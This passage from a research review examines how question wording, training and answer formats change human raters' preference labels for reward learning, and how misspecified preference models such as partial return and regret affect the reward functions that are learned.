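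Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people's intuition instead of teaching them to calculate. They refer to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The idea is plausible because people in their control groups chose the path that regret favors around 70% of the time without being taught the rule. Nobody has tested this kind of training yet. In one version, researchers would show raters many pairs of paths, ask for quick answers and tell them each time which path reflected the better decision, without mentioning scores.

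Raters might learn a cue that works only on the practice maps. For example, "choose the one that ends closer to the goal" works on open roads but not when the short way leads through an asteroid field. A developer would have to test raters on maps where the obvious cues fail.

### The cost of a lesson

The researchers paid $7.50 a session for the training experiment and $3.75 for the wording experiment, because people who didn't learn a preference model finished in about half the time. With 50 comparisons per session, that is 15 cents per comparison in the training experiment and 7.5 cents in the wording experiment.

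A company that employs the same raters for months could spread the cost of the lesson over many comparisons. If the lesson costs $3.75 per rater and each rater then compares 5,000 pairs, it adds less than a tenth of a cent per pair, not counting any extra time raters spend calculating. But the saving depends on raters remembering the lesson, and these raters began the test soon after it ended.

### What lasts when people learn to teach robots

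Robotics researchers have more experience training people to teach machines, usually by demonstration. In the simplest case, a person shows the robot which movement to make in various situations, and the robot learns to imitate it. Many people do this badly at first. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, found that evaluation and feedback made teaching about 169% to 180% more efficient than without guidance.

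Part of the benefit can remain after the feedback stops. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) had 32 novices teach a simulated robot arm to reach a point. Half saw an arrow for the ideal action next to the one they had given. After eight rounds, the error in what the robot learned from this group was 69% lower than at the start. Once the arrows were removed, it was still 51% lower. It was also 50% lower when the group taught the arm to reach a line, which they had not practised with guidance. The group that never saw arrows barely improved. In a second experiment, with a physical arm and 32 other novices, most of those without arrows experimented with the direction of the movements they gave but failed to adjust the size.

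People may carry over a lesson best when they can turn it into a simple rule. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* (Sakr, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 24 novices taught a robot to get through a maze from anywhere in a starting area. During three training rounds, an augmented-reality headset highlighted the places where the robot most needed another demonstration. Participants learned that a few demonstrations from the corners were enough. The median number of demonstrations fell from six or seven to four, while the robot succeeded about as often. Efficiency, the robot's success rate divided by the number of demonstrations, rose by 140% to 164% on the same maze and by 146% to 198% on a reversed version.

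All 24 people received training, so ordinary practice could account for some of the improvement. Still, a rule like "use the corners" is easy to apply to a new maze, much as "add up the score" is to a new grid world. Regret doesn't reduce to a rule like that, because raters have to plan new routes for every map. Participants also couldn't always tell that they had improved. Eight of the 24 thought they had done worse after training, which is a reason for caution about the regret group's self-rated skill in the space task.

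*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) is the closest parallel to preference training, since people scored a robot's actions instead of demonstrating them. Ten novices assigned rewards with a slider and saw the ideal reward on a second bar. The exercises changed one thing at a time, such as the robot's distance from the target or the size of its movement, and ended with random examples. Ten others did the exercises without seeing the ideal reward.

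After training, the error in people's rewards was 83% lower on the skill they had practised and 64% lower on a new one. The error in the robot's path fell by 89% on the practised skill and by 70% on the new one, though the second drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several paths earn the same total reward on the new skill, so better rewards needn't bring the robot closer to the one path they used as the standard. With ten people per group, the experiment could also easily miss a real improvement.

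Sun and colleagues' slider training taught people what to reward, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery lessons had already taught the rewards and aimed to change only how people used them to choose. In the slider training, the ideal reward discourages large movements, so trainees learned to give the lowest possible score to a big movement that brought the arm straight to its target, which Sun and colleagues call counterintuitive. The training's success therefore shows that people can quickly learn a designer's standard, but it does not show that they can learn a new way to express their own.

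Practising on several tasks may help with skills that are harder to state as a rule. Robots can reuse parts of a long task, such as placing a fork, if the teacher demonstrates them separately. In *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues found that most people didn't do this naturally. Of the kinds of training they compared, only expert videos about the same task helped.

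In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability* (Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), 28 people taught a practice task and then four others, including packing boxes and setting a table. After each of the four, they watched a video of an expert teaching the same task. Participants got better at dividing up each new task before seeing the expert's solution (*p* < 0.001), and they became faster. The sessions took three hours, and each participant received $50. Since everyone watched the videos, it isn't clear how much the videos helped beyond the practice itself.

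Regret training could use the same approach, with raters applying the rule in several small grid worlds before they judge the real task. They would practice planning routes under different rewards, which they can't do in a single delivery task. The extra practice would lengthen the session, so if Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are right about fatigue, it would be better to spread the lessons over several days.

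Individual feedback might save some of that time. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) presents a program that learns how a person's driving demonstrations go wrong and gives that person feedback on how to improve. The feedback improved both the demonstrations and what the agent learned on new tasks (*p* = 0.045). A similar program for raters could distinguish someone who forgets the penalty for asteroids from someone who looks only at the score so far, and give each different practice.

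Zhu and colleagues, Sakr and colleagues and Sun and colleagues each ran their follow-up tests in the same experiment as the training. The tests show that people can keep an improvement after the guidance stops, but not that it lasts for weeks. A developer could check whether it lasts by occasionally mixing pairs from the training task into a rater's normal work. The developer knows the rewards in that task, so a drop in the rater's agreement with the target model would show when the rater needs another lesson.

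## Changing the question and the form of the answer

A lesson takes time, and it requires a quantity that people can learn to calculate. Raters probably couldn't be taught to add up the rewards in a chatbot's answer, for example. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore also tried a much simpler intervention, changing only the question that raters see with the clips.

### Three questions about the same clips

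Three groups of nine raters had the same lessons about the delivery task and compared the same pairs of segments. Only the question differed:

- The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
- The partial-return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- The regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers chose the two steering questions by voting. They all suggested wordings, the first author shortlisted three for each preference model, and everyone ranked the shortlisted questions by how well they expected each to work. The losing questions for partial return were "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?" and "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?" For regret, they were "Which path shows better decision-making?" and "Which path is more likely to be taken by an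 expert?"

| Question | Target model | Control group's match | Steered group's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better immediate outcomes | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Better decision-making | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The question about immediate outcomes seems to have worked. Accuracy (*p* = 0.016) and loss both improved significantly. But if a rater's answers have a correlation of 0.05, as assumed earlier, the 10.4-point gain is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

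The question about decision-making had no clear effect. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mark it in their summary table as a non-significant trend in the hoped-for direction. Only the loss improved, and barely (*p* = 0.69). There was also little room for improvement, since people who had taken the full regret lesson reached only 75.4% accuracy.

For partial return, the new question achieved about half as much as the lesson combined with a question that named the score. The researchers' plots suggest it didn't achieve more because raters who were asked about immediate outcomes still tended to favour the van whose prospects had improved by the end of the clip. "Outcomes" may be too loose a word, because stopping two squares from the destination is also an outcome. The candidate question that wasn't chosen, about the task ending after the path, leaves less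 room for this reading, since a good position is worth nothing once the task is over. It might have done better, but nobody has tested it.

### A question that moved raters towards the wrong model

The second wording experiment used the map with random tunnels, where regret and change in expected return can favour different paths. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination but a bad one close to it.

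Suppose driving on is worth 41 points, and a tunnel leads with equal odds to a place worth 49 or one worth 37. The tunnel is worth 43 on average, so entering it is the right choice. Van A enters and comes out at the worse exit, while Van B drives on.

| | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected total before the choice | 43 | 43 |
| Best expected total after the segment | 37 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |
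| Change in expected return | −6 | −2 |

A rater who follows regret chooses A with probability 0.88. For a rater who follows change in expected return, the probability is 0.02.

Ten raters answered the question about decision-making, ten answered the control question, and ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant the last wording to draw attention to what the van had earned and where it ended up, both of which count toward the change in expected return.

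Neither question clearly made people's answers fit its target model better. Change in expected return matched 69.4% of the answers to the "start with" question, compared with 67.8% in the control group. Regret matched 61.2% of the answers to the decision-making question, below the control group's 65.9%. The loss under each target model fell slightly, but not significantly (*p* = 0.88 and *p* = 0.41).

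The only significant shift was unintended. Raters who saw the "start with" question had a lower loss under the regret model than the control group did. Their loss was even lower than that of the raters whose question was supposed to favour regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report *p* < 0.05 for the shift in the main text and *p* < 0.01 in an appendix. It could still be a fluke, given ten raters per group and several comparisons.

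If the effect is real, it may come from a second meaning of "start with". A person could take the question to be about which path they would set out on, before knowing where the tunnel leads. They would then judge the decision and ignore the luck of the exit, so a rater who understood the sentence would give the answer that regret predicts.

### How to test a wording

Only one of the four attempts to steer raters with a question visibly changed how well their answers fit the target model. The people who wrote the questions had studied these preference models for years, yet their vote was a poor guide to which wording would work. A developer should therefore test several wordings on raters and compare the answers with every plausible preference model, because checking only the target model would have missed the shift towards regret.

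Such a test needs more people than these experiments had. Suppose a preference model matches 70% of answers to the ordinary question and each rater labels 50 pairs, with the same correlation of 0.05. A developer would need about 90 raters per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points, or about 23 for a gain of ten. At $3.75 a session, the 90-rater test would cost around $340 per wording, or roughly double if half the raters fail the comprehension test, as they did here.

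The test also has to use a task with known rewards, such as the delivery map. A phrase that works for paths on a map may mean something else to a person comparing two chatbot answers.

### What each kind of answer assumes

The form of the answer matters as well as the question. A rater might be allowed to say "same" or "can't tell", give a score, say how much better one option is, or choose between whole groups of clips. Each form gives the learner different information, and using that information requires a suitable assumption and loss function.

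In the table, $d$ is the first option's score minus the second's, where a higher score is better. When the statistic is regret, the score is the negated regret.

| Answer | What the learner assumes about the rater | Loss that fits |
|---|---|---|
| "The first is better" | Chooses the better option more reliably as the gap grows | $-\log \text{logistic}(d)$ |
| "Same" | Sees no difference in value | Average of the losses for the two possible choices |
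| "Can't tell" | Has a reason for not answering that is unrelated to the values | None, since the learner drops the pair |
| A rating from 1 to 7 | Uses one fixed scale, with equal steps, for every option | Squared error |
| "The first is much better" | Uses stronger words for bigger gaps | $-\log \text{logistic}(d - m)$, with a larger margin $m$ for stronger words |
| "This group is better" | Compares the groups' averages | $-\log \text{logistic}(\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the difference in averages |

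The studies below measured how consistent or useful such answers are. They didn't test whether the form of an answer moves people towards preferences based on partial return or regret, which would require an experiment like the delivery task.

### Ties and "can't tell"

With the label (0.5, 0.5), a "same" answer counts as half a vote for each segment. The loss is 0.69 when the two segments' statistics are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1 and 2.51 when they differ by 5. The learner therefore moves its estimates for the two segments closer together.

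This goes too far if people also answer "same" when they notice a small difference but don't think it matters. A better model for such raters has a threshold $t$. They choose the first segment with probability $\text{logistic}(d - t)$, the second with probability $\text{logistic}(-d - t)$, and otherwise answer "same". If $t$ is 1 and the first segment is better by 1, they choose the first 50% of the time, the second 12% of the time, and answer "same" 38% of the time. The learner can estimate $t$ from the data and use the ordinary cross-entropy loss on all three answers.

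Some researchers discard ties instead. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) did so in *Peering Through Preferences* because they believed a learner can't use ties in a loss for comparisons, although the half-vote label makes this possible. Without the ties, nothing stops the learner from giving very different scores to two responses that people consider equally good.

A rater who answers "can't tell" hasn't said that the two clips are equal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drop these answers, which is reasonable if raters skip pairs for reasons unrelated to the rewards. But raters probably skip the hard pairs, which makes the remaining answers look more consistent than they would if raters had judged every pair. Raters who had learned to calculate partial return skipped only 3 of 500 pairs, while the control group skipped 27. Too few pairs were skipped to explain the main results, but the difference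 shows that an intervention can also change which pairs people are willing to judge.

People don't always keep the two answers apart. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways of giving feedback to a program that adjusts its output to a person's taste. They wrote the paper in 2022 but did not publish it until 2026. Each of the 360 participants used one interface to improve either summaries of three news articles or the colours of three photos:

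- a slider for one result at a time
- a choice between two results, with ties
- a slider for each of several results
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking in which people could also leave gaps to show how far apart the results were

Every interface included an "I don't know" option. The program showed more or less random results for the first four rounds, then used the feedback to propose new ones, for up to 20 rounds in total.

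In the text task, people who had to rank results without ties answered "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could give ties, according to the fitted model. Presumably some of them were indifferent and had no other way to say so. A developer who removes the "same" button and drops the "can't tell" answers may therefore be discarding ties without knowing it.

### Ratings and strength of preference

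A rating contains more detail than a choice, but the learner has to assume that a 6 always means the same thing. Suppose a generous rater gives one response a 7 and a strict rater gives another a 5, although both would prefer the second response if they saw them together. A learner that takes the ratings at face value will rank the first response higher. A direct comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both responses at the same time.

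Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Separately, annotators chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers then compared these choices with the preferences implied by the ratings. The two disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons when people gave the feedback, and on 59.4% of about 42,000 when the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

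This overstates how often the two methods favour *opposite* responses, because rating two responses equally counts as a disagreement whenever the annotator chose one of them directly. People also disagree when they use the same method. A fourth person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even when counting half a match if just one side said "equal". The responses in pairs with inconsistent feedback also tended to be closer in quality.

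Still, some of the gap seems to come from the form of the answer. Annotators rated denser responses higher but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two responses directly. A person who sees only one confident, detailed response may not notice a mistake that a second response would expose.

The choice of method also affected the evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and minimised the squared error, and they used the logistic loss for the comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of several Alpaca responses, and people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model.

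| How people judged the responses | Gain over plain Alpaca, reward model trained on comparisons | Gain over plain Alpaca, reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Ratings | 4 points | 5 points |

The comparison-trained system looked twice as good as the other when judged by comparisons, but about equal when judged by ratings. A developer who uses the same form of feedback for training and evaluation may therefore think a system is better when it was only trained on the form of feedback used to judge it.

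Ratings do have the advantage of putting responses to different requests on one scale, whereas comparisons usually involve two responses to the same request. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* that comparing only responses to the same request misses part of what people prefer, and they also have annotators compare responses to different requests.

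A strength-of-preference scale is meant to combine the two methods by having the rater say whether the chosen option is slightly or much better. The learner can treat the answer as a probability. If "slightly better" means that the rater would make the same choice 75% of the time, the label becomes (0.75, 0.25), and the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.10. If "much better" means 95%, the best-fitting difference is 2.94. With the margin loss in the table, the words instead describe the size of the gap, and the learner is trained to score the options at least roughly that far apart.

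Under the logistic preference model, a bigger gap between two options makes the choice more predictable, so certainty and size are the same thing. People, however, can be certain about a small difference. If two holiday plans are identical except that one costs five dollars less, almost everyone will choose the cheaper one without hesitation, but few will call it much better. The instructions should therefore state whether "much better" refers to how sure the rater is or how much the difference matters.

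In Ou and colleagues' study, people using the ranking with gaps placed each result on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent". In the photo task, this interface produced higher scores than every other, whether participants gave the scores directly or the program inferred them from rankings. In the text task, it clearly beat only the single slider. The simple choice between two results is ahead of it for text in the study's table, although the researchers write that the ranking with gaps won in both tasks.

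The program in the study learned from the order of the results and discarded ties and "I don't know" answers. Much of the extra detail therefore went unused, and a learner designed for the ranking with gaps might do better. The study's evidence against the single slider is stronger. In both tasks, people needed more rounds with the slider than when they chose between two results. Choosing between two results was also the quickest way to complete a round, so it remains a sensible option when raters have little time.

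### Choosing between groups

Raters can also judge many clips at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that arranges an agent's clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The rater selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong and chooses the better group. The chart shows which pairs the reward models disagree about, but it hides the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the rater.

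The software then turns this one choice into several ordinary comparisons. If one group has five clips and the other has three, the software makes five pairs in which every clip appears at least once. An earlier method would use all fifteen possible pairs, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried it, the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Splitting a choice between groups into pairs of clips is safe only if the clips in each group are similar. Suppose one group contains clips worth 10 and 2, and the other contains two clips worth 5. A rater who compares the averages, 6 and 5, will choose the first group. The software may then create one correct label, 10 over 5, and one false label, 2 over 5. The ordinary loss counts each derived pair as a separate judgment by the rater. A loss based on the difference in averages would avoid the false label and count the choice as a single piece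 of evidence.

Kompatscher and colleagues first tested the method with simulated raters on six tasks. When the simulated rater chose the groups, the agents' average normalised reward was 69% higher than with ordinary pairs (*p* = 0.009). When the software chose the groups, the gain was 41% and not statistically significant. Once the researchers gave all methods the same number of derived comparisons, the advantage of rater-chosen groups was no longer significant (*p* = 0.08), and software-chosen groups did worse than ordinary pairs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting more labels per decision, and some of it perhaps from letting raters pick informative examples. The simulated raters picked their groups using the true rewards, which real people can only estimate by watching.

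Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning then used each interface for 21 minutes to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. The group interface yielded 86.7% more comparisons, though not 86.7% more judgments, because one choice between groups counts as several comparisons. Of these comparisons, 10.8% contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. Robots taught with the group interface earned 61% more reward on average, but with ten people this difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use.

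### Letting raters fix what they dislike

A rater shown two bad options can say which is less bad, but not what a good one would look like. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 professional designers to give feedback on AI-generated web pages in four ways, for 10.5 minutes each. To check the resulting labels, six researchers chose the better design in pairs of pages, without knowing which one the label favoured.

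| Form of feedback | Number collected | How often the researchers agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Writing comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Marking up the page | 181 | 63.6% |
| Editing the page | 64 | 76.1% |

For edits, the edited page is labelled as better than the original. For comments and markings, a language model revised the page according to the feedback, and the revised version is labelled as better. Labels from comments and markings therefore also depend on how well the language model carried out the designer's wishes.

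The agreement rates don't isolate the effect of the form of the answer, because the pairs also differed. The designers chose between two pages that had both passed a quality filter, so many of their choices were close. An edited page differs from the original mainly in the faults a professional has just repaired, so the better version should be easier to recognise.

Wu and colleagues trained their reward models with a loss that demands a fixed margin $m$ between the score of the preferred page, $s^+$, and that of the other page, $s^-$:

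$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

(The formula printed in the paper reverses the sign of the score difference.) The loss is zero once the preferred page scores at least $m$ higher than the other. This works for edits if every edit is a real improvement, but it demands the same margin for a new button colour as for a complete redesign. It works badly for close choices between two pages, because it forces the scores apart even when the designer barely preferred one.

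The researchers then trained web-page generators with each reward model and judged the pages without knowing which generator had made them. The markings produced the best generator overall, although there were only 181 marked-up pages, compared with more than a thousand choices. Edits had the highest agreement but took almost three and a half minutes each, so the designers finished only about a third as many edits as marked-up pages.

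## How much the learned reward functions improve

Developers collect preferences to get an agent that behaves well, so better conformity is useful only if it leads to better reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned reward functions from each group's labels and checked how well an agent following them would do. The steered groups' labels usually led to better behaviour than the control group's. But the improvement wasn't closely related to conformity, and training raters in partial return led to worse behaviour.

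### From labels to a score

For each experiment, the test went as follows:

1. The researchers cut every group's labels down to the size of the smallest group, which was 1,793 labels for the display experiment, 473 for training and 434 for wording.
2. They split the labels at random into training sets of equal size. They did this ten times for each of several sizes.
3. For each training set, a program looked for the reward function with the lowest cross-entropy loss under the target model.
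4. Another program worked out the best policy for that reward function.
5. The researchers calculated the average return of this policy under the true rewards, across all starting positions.

They put this return on a scale where 0 is as good as moving at random and 1 is the best possible:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{V^\pi - V^{\text{random}}}{V^* - V^{\text{random}}}$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the average return of the policy being scored. If the best policy earned 40 points on average and random driving earned −60, a policy that earned 30 would score 0.9. The researchers considered a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, and compared groups by the share of training sets that led to near-optimal policies.

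The test measures behaviour, so a reward function can pass it despite errors. For example, overrating coins does no harm if no coin is worth a detour even at the inflated value. The same function might fail on another map, but the test used the map that the labels came from.

The researchers plotted the share of near-optimal results against the size of the training set and judged the differences by eye, without significance tests. The repeated splits make these curves smoother but add no new raters. Splitting 473 labels into sets of about 47, ten times, gives 100 reward functions that all depend on the same ten people. One or two unusual raters could therefore cause a gap between two curves. The groups generally ranked in the same order when results only had to be better than random driving.

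### Conformity and reward learning side by side

The table compares each steered group with its control group. The conformity columns give the share of answers that match the noiseless target model.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group's match | Steered group's match | Reward functions compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the statistic | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better, but equal for the largest training sets |
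| Displaying the statistic | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
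| Rewording, map with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Rewording, map with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Better for larger training sets, equal or worse for smaller ones |

Eight of the ten comparisons favour the steered group. This is encouraging, but the two comparisons in each experiment share a control group, so one control group that did poorly by chance could account for two of the eight.

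Another problem with the result for displaying partial return is that the steered group's reward functions might have been better even if the display had changed nobody's answers. The share of pairs in which one segment ended early was more than twice as large in that group's labels as in the control group's. A learner that assumes partial return needs such pairs, for reasons explained below, and cutting the datasets to the same size doesn't remove the difference.

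In two cases, the change in conformity clearly did not match the change in the learned reward functions. Training towards partial return raised conformity by 21.8 percentage points, but the reward functions got worse. The reward functions improved with training towards regret before a new task, although conformity stayed about the same. According to the paper's conclusion, all the training-based interventions produced more aligned reward functions, but its summary table lists the opposite effect for training towards partial return.

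Chance could explain the second case, given ten raters per group and no significance test. Another possible explanation is that some mistakes do more damage than others. Suppose a model matches 70% of the answers in two sets of labels. In one set, raters slip at random on 30% of every kind of pair. Most answers about each kind are still right, so a learner with enough data can recover the rewards. In the other set, raters make no random slips but always ignore the extra penalty for brick. Because their mistakes are all in the same direction, the learner concludes that brick has no extra penalty. Regret training might have reduced systematic mistakes like these without changing the total number of mistakes, though nobody has checked.

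### A constant that most comparisons can't reveal

The case of partial-return training has a more definite explanation, which Knox and colleagues had worked out in 2022. Suppose we add a constant $c$ to the reward for every step. A segment with $|\sigma|$ steps then gains $c|\sigma|$, and the difference between two segments becomes

$$\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r + c\,\big(|\sigma_1| - |\sigma_2|\big)$$

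If the segments have the same length, the last term is zero. The partial-return model then gives every answer the same probability as before, so the learner cannot determine $c$ from any number of such comparisons.

The constant can still reverse the best behaviour. Adding 2 to every reward on the delivery map means that an ordinary move earns 1 point instead of losing 1, and the destination earns 52 instead of 50. A van next to the destination would then earn 52 points by finishing at once, but 152 by driving back and forth for 100 moves first, so it should never finish.

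Pairs in which one segment ends early can reveal the constant. If van A reaches the destination on its second move while van B is still driving after three, the true rewards give A 49 points and B −3, a gap of 52. Adding 2 to every reward gives A 53 and B 3, so the gap shrinks to 50.

A gap of 50 and a gap of 52 both make the choice almost certain, so a single answer tells the learner little about the constant. But many such answers together can shift its estimate in either direction. Let $m$ be the learner's estimate for an ordinary move, $G$ for the destination and $S$ for hitting a sheep, and suppose equal-length pairs have already fixed the differences $G - m$ and $m - S$.

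- **One van reaches the destination in two moves, the other is still driving after three.** The gap in favour of the first van is $(m + G) - 3m = (G - m) - m$. The learner can make the expected answer more likely by *lowering* $m$.
- **One van hits a sheep on its second move, the other is still driving after three.** The gap in favour of the second van is $3m - (m + S) = (m - S) + m$. The learner can make the expected answer more likely by *raising* $m$.

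If the data contain many sheep and few successful deliveries, the learner may assign positive reward to driving itself. This fits Knox and colleagues' finding that the partial-return learner needed early endings of both kinds on this map.

Regret doesn't have this problem. When the shift in rewards makes driving around earn points, finishing becomes a mistake with positive regret. Raters who follow regret under the true rewards would still choose the van that finishes, so their answers would contradict the shifted reward function.

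The constant is also harmless when every episode has the same length, because each policy then gains the same amount. Training a chatbot on single responses meets this condition. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often give their tasks a fixed length. But fixing the length changes the task, since an agent that succeeds early has to keep going until time runs out.

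### Fifty extra labels

The display experiment included pairs chosen to reveal the constant. In the training and wording experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues relied mostly on random moves to be more realistic, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had a segment that ended early.

To test whether this explained the poor reward functions, the researchers added 50 labelled pairs to each group's data from the training experiment. In each new pair, one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. The researchers labelled these pairs with the partial-return model and the true rewards instead of asking people to judge them.

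With the extra labels, learning under partial return produced near-optimal behaviour more often for every group and every size of training set, so missing pairs were at least part of the problem. Learning under regret gave about the same results as before, which is expected if regret labels already contain the information that the extra labels add.

The check was generous because the new labels contained no human error and all pushed the estimated reward for a move down, which is the right direction in this task. The missing pairs can explain why the control and partial-return groups both did badly, but not why the trained raters' labels did worse, since both groups judged the same pairs. The wording experiment also drew on these pairs, and there the question aimed at partial return led to better reward functions than the neutral one.

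The partial-return learner did well with labels from raters trained in regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it may have learned advantages and treated them as rewards, which can still produce good behaviour, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the control group's natural tendency towards regret may have made its labels more useful in the same way.

A developer who trains raters in partial return should therefore also choose the pairs so that the clips vary in length, for example by including early successes and early failures.

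### How much a wrong model matters

Theorists have asked more generally how far people can depart from the assumed model before the learned reward function becomes inaccurate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for learning from demonstrations, where the learner infers rewards from a person's actions instead of their comparisons. Its results are partly worrying and partly encouraging.

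In any task with continuous actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still cause a huge error in the inferred rewards. But the proof requires the person to depart from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

The hopeful result is a bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the reward function and $\hat\theta$ the learned ones. Under certain conditions,

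$$\text{expected } \|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{k} \times \text{model error}$$

The model error measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from those the learner assumes. The number $k$ measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the parameters move away from the best ones. Halving the model error halves the bound, so answers that fit the model better should lead to better reward functions. In a lunar landing game with ten human players, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how people played.

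The bound requires $k$ to be positive, and Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify a single correct reward function. Comparisons of equal-length segments under partial return violate both conditions because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the fit, so $k$ is zero in that direction and there is no bound. Labels can then conform much better to the preference model while the learned reward function stays bad, as seems to have happened with partial-return training.

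Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions. If one reward function gives a coin 0.01, another gives it −0.01, and both give everything else 0, the two are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

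In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that only three kinds of change, alone or in combination, leave that order intact. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. The third gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so that whatever is added when the agent enters a state is subtracted, after discounting, when it leaves.

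Raters who care about where a clip ends can produce a change that isn't on this list. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out, using comparisons like those in RLHF. In their model, the reward depends only on the state the agent is in. A rater compares two single steps from the same state, one leading to $s$ and the other to $s'$, and judges them by the rewards plus the value $V$ of where each step ends. Since the starting state is the same, the rater's choice depends on

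$$V(s) - V(s')$$

The learner assumes partial return and explains the same choice by

$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s')$$

With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the best-fitting $\hat r$ is $V$ plus a constant. The learned reward function therefore incorrectly treats the value of a state, which includes all the later reward the rater hopes for, as the reward for being in that state.

We can make their example concrete with a robot cook that waits for orders, prepares food and serves it. An order arrives with a probability of 5% per step. The reward is 0 for each step of waiting, -1 for each step of preparation and 21 for serving a meal. A cook that works properly waits 20 steps on average, prepares for one and serves for one, so it gets a total reward of 20 in 22 steps, or about 0.91 per step.

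| State | True reward | Learned reward (setting waiting to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing | −1 | 18.2 |
| Serving | 21 | 20.1 |

Preparing food gets a learned reward of 18.2 because it leads to a meal. This is −1 for preparing plus 21 for the meal, minus the 0.91 per step that the cook would have earned on average anyway. Under the learned rewards, working properly earns (18.2 + 20.1) / 22, or about 1.7 per step, while preparing food forever earns 18.2 per step. The trained cook will therefore never serve a meal, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible.

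In this example, an advantage would have been harmless because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. That value cancels out of the comparisons here, and a reward for just being in a state cannot subtract it.

With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, even a slight mixture leads to the worst policy if serving is worth enough and orders are rare enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to what is good in itself but can easily linger at a step on the way to it. Training raters in partial return could prevent this mistake, because their answers would no longer include the value of the state where a clip ends.

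### Choosing a target model

Partial return is easier for raters to calculate, and training in it carried over to a new task, but people agree more with the regret rule. At the end of the training experiment, raters said how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, and the gap was similar on the new task.

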